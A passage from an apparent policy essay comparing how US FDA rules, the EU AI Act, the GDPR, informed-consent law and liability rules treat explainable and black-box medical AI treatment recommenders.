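| Supports the doctor's decision | Meets it with a ranked list | Fails, though the FDA might not enforce the rules if only one drug is appropriate |
| Lets the doctor review the basis | Meets it if the company describes its data and tests | Fails |
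| Outcome | Exempt | A device |

The 2026 revision makes the formula's case slightly stronger. Cholesterol affects which drug the formula ranks first, although the developers of the real model do not explain why. The 2022 wording required doctors to understand and accept an input's relevance "to the clinical decision being made". Cholesterol more easily meets the 2026 requirement of relevance to patient care.

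The second company could make its network look much more like an exempt product. It could show a ranked list of drugs instead of just one, and publish the inputs, the training data and the test results. It could also use a post hoc method such as SHAP to list the measurements that most influenced each recommendation. The FDA does not specify whether a list that only approximates their influence would be enough. If it is, the company could qualify for the exemption without making errors easier to find, since in experiments similar lists did little to help doctors recognise bad advice.

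The exemption can therefore favour the worse product. The formula could reach patients without FDA review even if it came from badly confounded records. A network that had improved patients' outcomes in a randomised trial would need FDA authorisation if its developer could not explain individual recommendations. The FDA could take the trial into account, so this requirement is not necessarily unfair to the developer. The greater risk is that doctors will trust the formula because they can read it.

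Some software cannot qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its recommendations. A program that reads biopsy slides is a device because it analyses medical images. The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too, because it recommends specific doses for urgent decisions and uses repeated measurements. The FDA counts hourly heart rate readings, for example, as a pattern. By contrast, the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a daily blood test to suggest several options for intravenous fluids.

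### European duties to hospitals

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places extensive duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. Others are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

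AI medical devices usually become high-risk through Annex I. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may avoid this classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Both of the invented diabetes products would probably be high-risk, however easy the formula is to read.

The developer's duty to be transparent is mainly to the "deployer", usually the hospital or clinic that uses the system. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

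The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The developer of a black box could argue that this requirement does not apply because its system has no such ability. The developer would still have to show that hospitals can interpret the output, but that might only mean knowing what a score of 0.7 means and how often such scores are right.

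Developers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these people be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A developer might meet the last requirement with an on-screen warning that doctors could read and then ignore.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on developers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. In a hospital, a doctor who has two minutes per patient may accept advice they would question if they had twenty, and a developer cannot control the hospital's staffing.

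### Duties postponed to 2028

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices would have applied from 2 August 2027 (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*). An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems classed as high-risk under Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Medical devices must meanwhile comply with the EU's existing device laws.

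MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, had wanted a larger change. It asked lawmakers to build the AI requirements into the device laws so that companies would not have to follow two sets of rules. Lawmakers refused in May 2026, although they exempted some industrial AI. But the Commission had separately proposed changing the device laws in December 2025. According to Osborne Clarke, that proposal would leave the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent. If lawmakers adopt it, the duties on transparency and oversight could change again before they take effect.

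### A right to explanation that misses most medical devices

The AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, which they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Choosing the wrong cancer treatment could well qualify. But the European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only under Annex I.

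A patient therefore could not use this right to find out why an ordinary treatment model recommended a drug. Annex III covers some health software, such as systems that triage emergency patients. But the hospital would have to explain only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which it could do without knowing how the model works. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to Annex III systems, according to the text published by activeMind.legal.

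*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the EU AI Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations. That is too broad, because the Act's right to an explanation is limited to systems listed in Annex III. The paper has a stronger case with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the safeguards include meaningful information about the logic involved. But a doctor usually makes the final decision about treatment, so Article 22 doesn't cover most medical AI.

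Ankolekar calls it a paradox that the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. Suppose a doctor approves a network's choice of drug after glancing at it for five seconds. The glance gives the patient almost no protection, but a hospital could cite it as proof that the decision was not fully automated.

Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful in a clinic. Ankolekar suggests judging explanations by whether patients can use them. A useful explanation could cover the system's recommendation, its confidence level, where it is known to perform poorly, and the alternatives. A hospital could check whether the explanation had worked by asking patients about these points afterwards. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and Ankolekar warns that too much technical detail can make patients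 defer to the doctor.

Even the developer of a black box could supply most of this, by testing how reliable the model is and where it performs poorly.

### What American patients have to be told

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate instead of monitoring the cancer. The doctor does not mention that the recommendation came from an AI system that analysed the patient's age, tumour size and other records. American law is unclear on whether the patient has given informed consent.

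Sara Gerke, a law professor and critic of post hoc explanations, told Medical Economics (2025) that consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. Her exceptions include cases where a patient asks directly or where the AI is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. Cohen's example could fall under the second exception. Doctors seldom discuss other decision aids, such as programs that read electrocardiograms, according to work by Michelle Mello and colleagues described in Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

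Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, proposes a clearer rule. Doctors would have to tell patients when AI was a meaningful participant in a judgement about diagnosis or treatment, but not when it was only a background tool. The argument has three main steps:

1. Under the standard from the case *Canterbury v. Spence*, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision.
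2. Courts already treat who makes a medical judgement as relevant, for example when another surgeon takes over, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.
3. An AI that shapes the judgement is relevant for the same reason, so the patient should know about it.

The rule would not require anyone to explain how the AI works. Patients could not veto the AI's use or demand human-only care. Rodriguez develops the argument for radiology and expects it to extend to cancer treatment and general decision support.

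A doctor could follow this rule even if the model were a complete black box, which makes it more practical than a duty to explain the model. But it is hard to say when AI becomes a "meaningful participant". In the sepsis experiment, the program's advice shifted the doses doctors chose, and a doctor might not notice such an influence. Hospitals could instead disclose every recommendation a doctor saw before deciding, but patients might then hear about so many minor programs that they stopped paying attention.

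Patients also can't judge whether an AI's advice is good just from knowing that it took part. Rodriguez's comparison with surgeons could support a stronger duty, since a patient who learns that another surgeon will operate may want to know that surgeon's results. A man who tests negative on Artera's prostate test may want to know how men with that result fared in the trial, and how certain those findings are.

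Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto patients. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), Spector-Bagdady and London, the philosopher who defended tested black boxes, call for separating respect for patients' autonomy from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly. Telling patients that a hospital uses an untested model does not make the model safer, and few patients could judge the risk better than the hospital.

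### Who answers for harm

No court appears to have decided who is liable when a doctor follows or rejects an unexplained treatment recommendation and the patient is harmed. In October 2025, Gerke described the case law on disclosing AI as limited. For now, lawyers have to apply ordinary legal rules.

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below an accepted professional standard and that this caused the injury. So the doctor usually answers for the decision, no matter who or what suggested it. A doctor who follows a model's recommendation of an unusual treatment takes a legal risk, especially if nobody can explain the recommendation. A doctor who rejects it and gives the usual treatment is fairly safe, even if the model was right. If the model recommends the usual treatment, the doctor is legally safer following it than choosing something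 else.

These rules could discourage doctors from using a black-box model that improves on normal practice. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients die on the usual drug and 7 on the drug the model recommends. Following the model would save three lives, but the families of the seven who died could argue that the doctor had departed from accepted care without a good reason. If the doctor had ignored the model, ten patients would have died, but their families couldn't make that argument because the patients had received accepted care.

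A randomised trial of the model would give the doctor a much better defence than a list of the measurements that influenced its recommendation. If professional guidelines then adopted the model, rejecting its advice could become legally riskier than following it.

Patients might also sue the hospital for choosing or maintaining a model carelessly, or the developer for selling a defective product. A defect in a black box is hard to prove because the patient may be unable to show what went wrong inside it. The developer could also argue that the doctor made the final decision. That argument would be stronger for software sold under the American exemption, which assumes that doctors can review the basis for the software's recommendations and will not rely primarily on them.

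The EU has tried to make such claims easier. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that the software was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume whichever point the patient has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but this may be hard if it cannot explain the model either.
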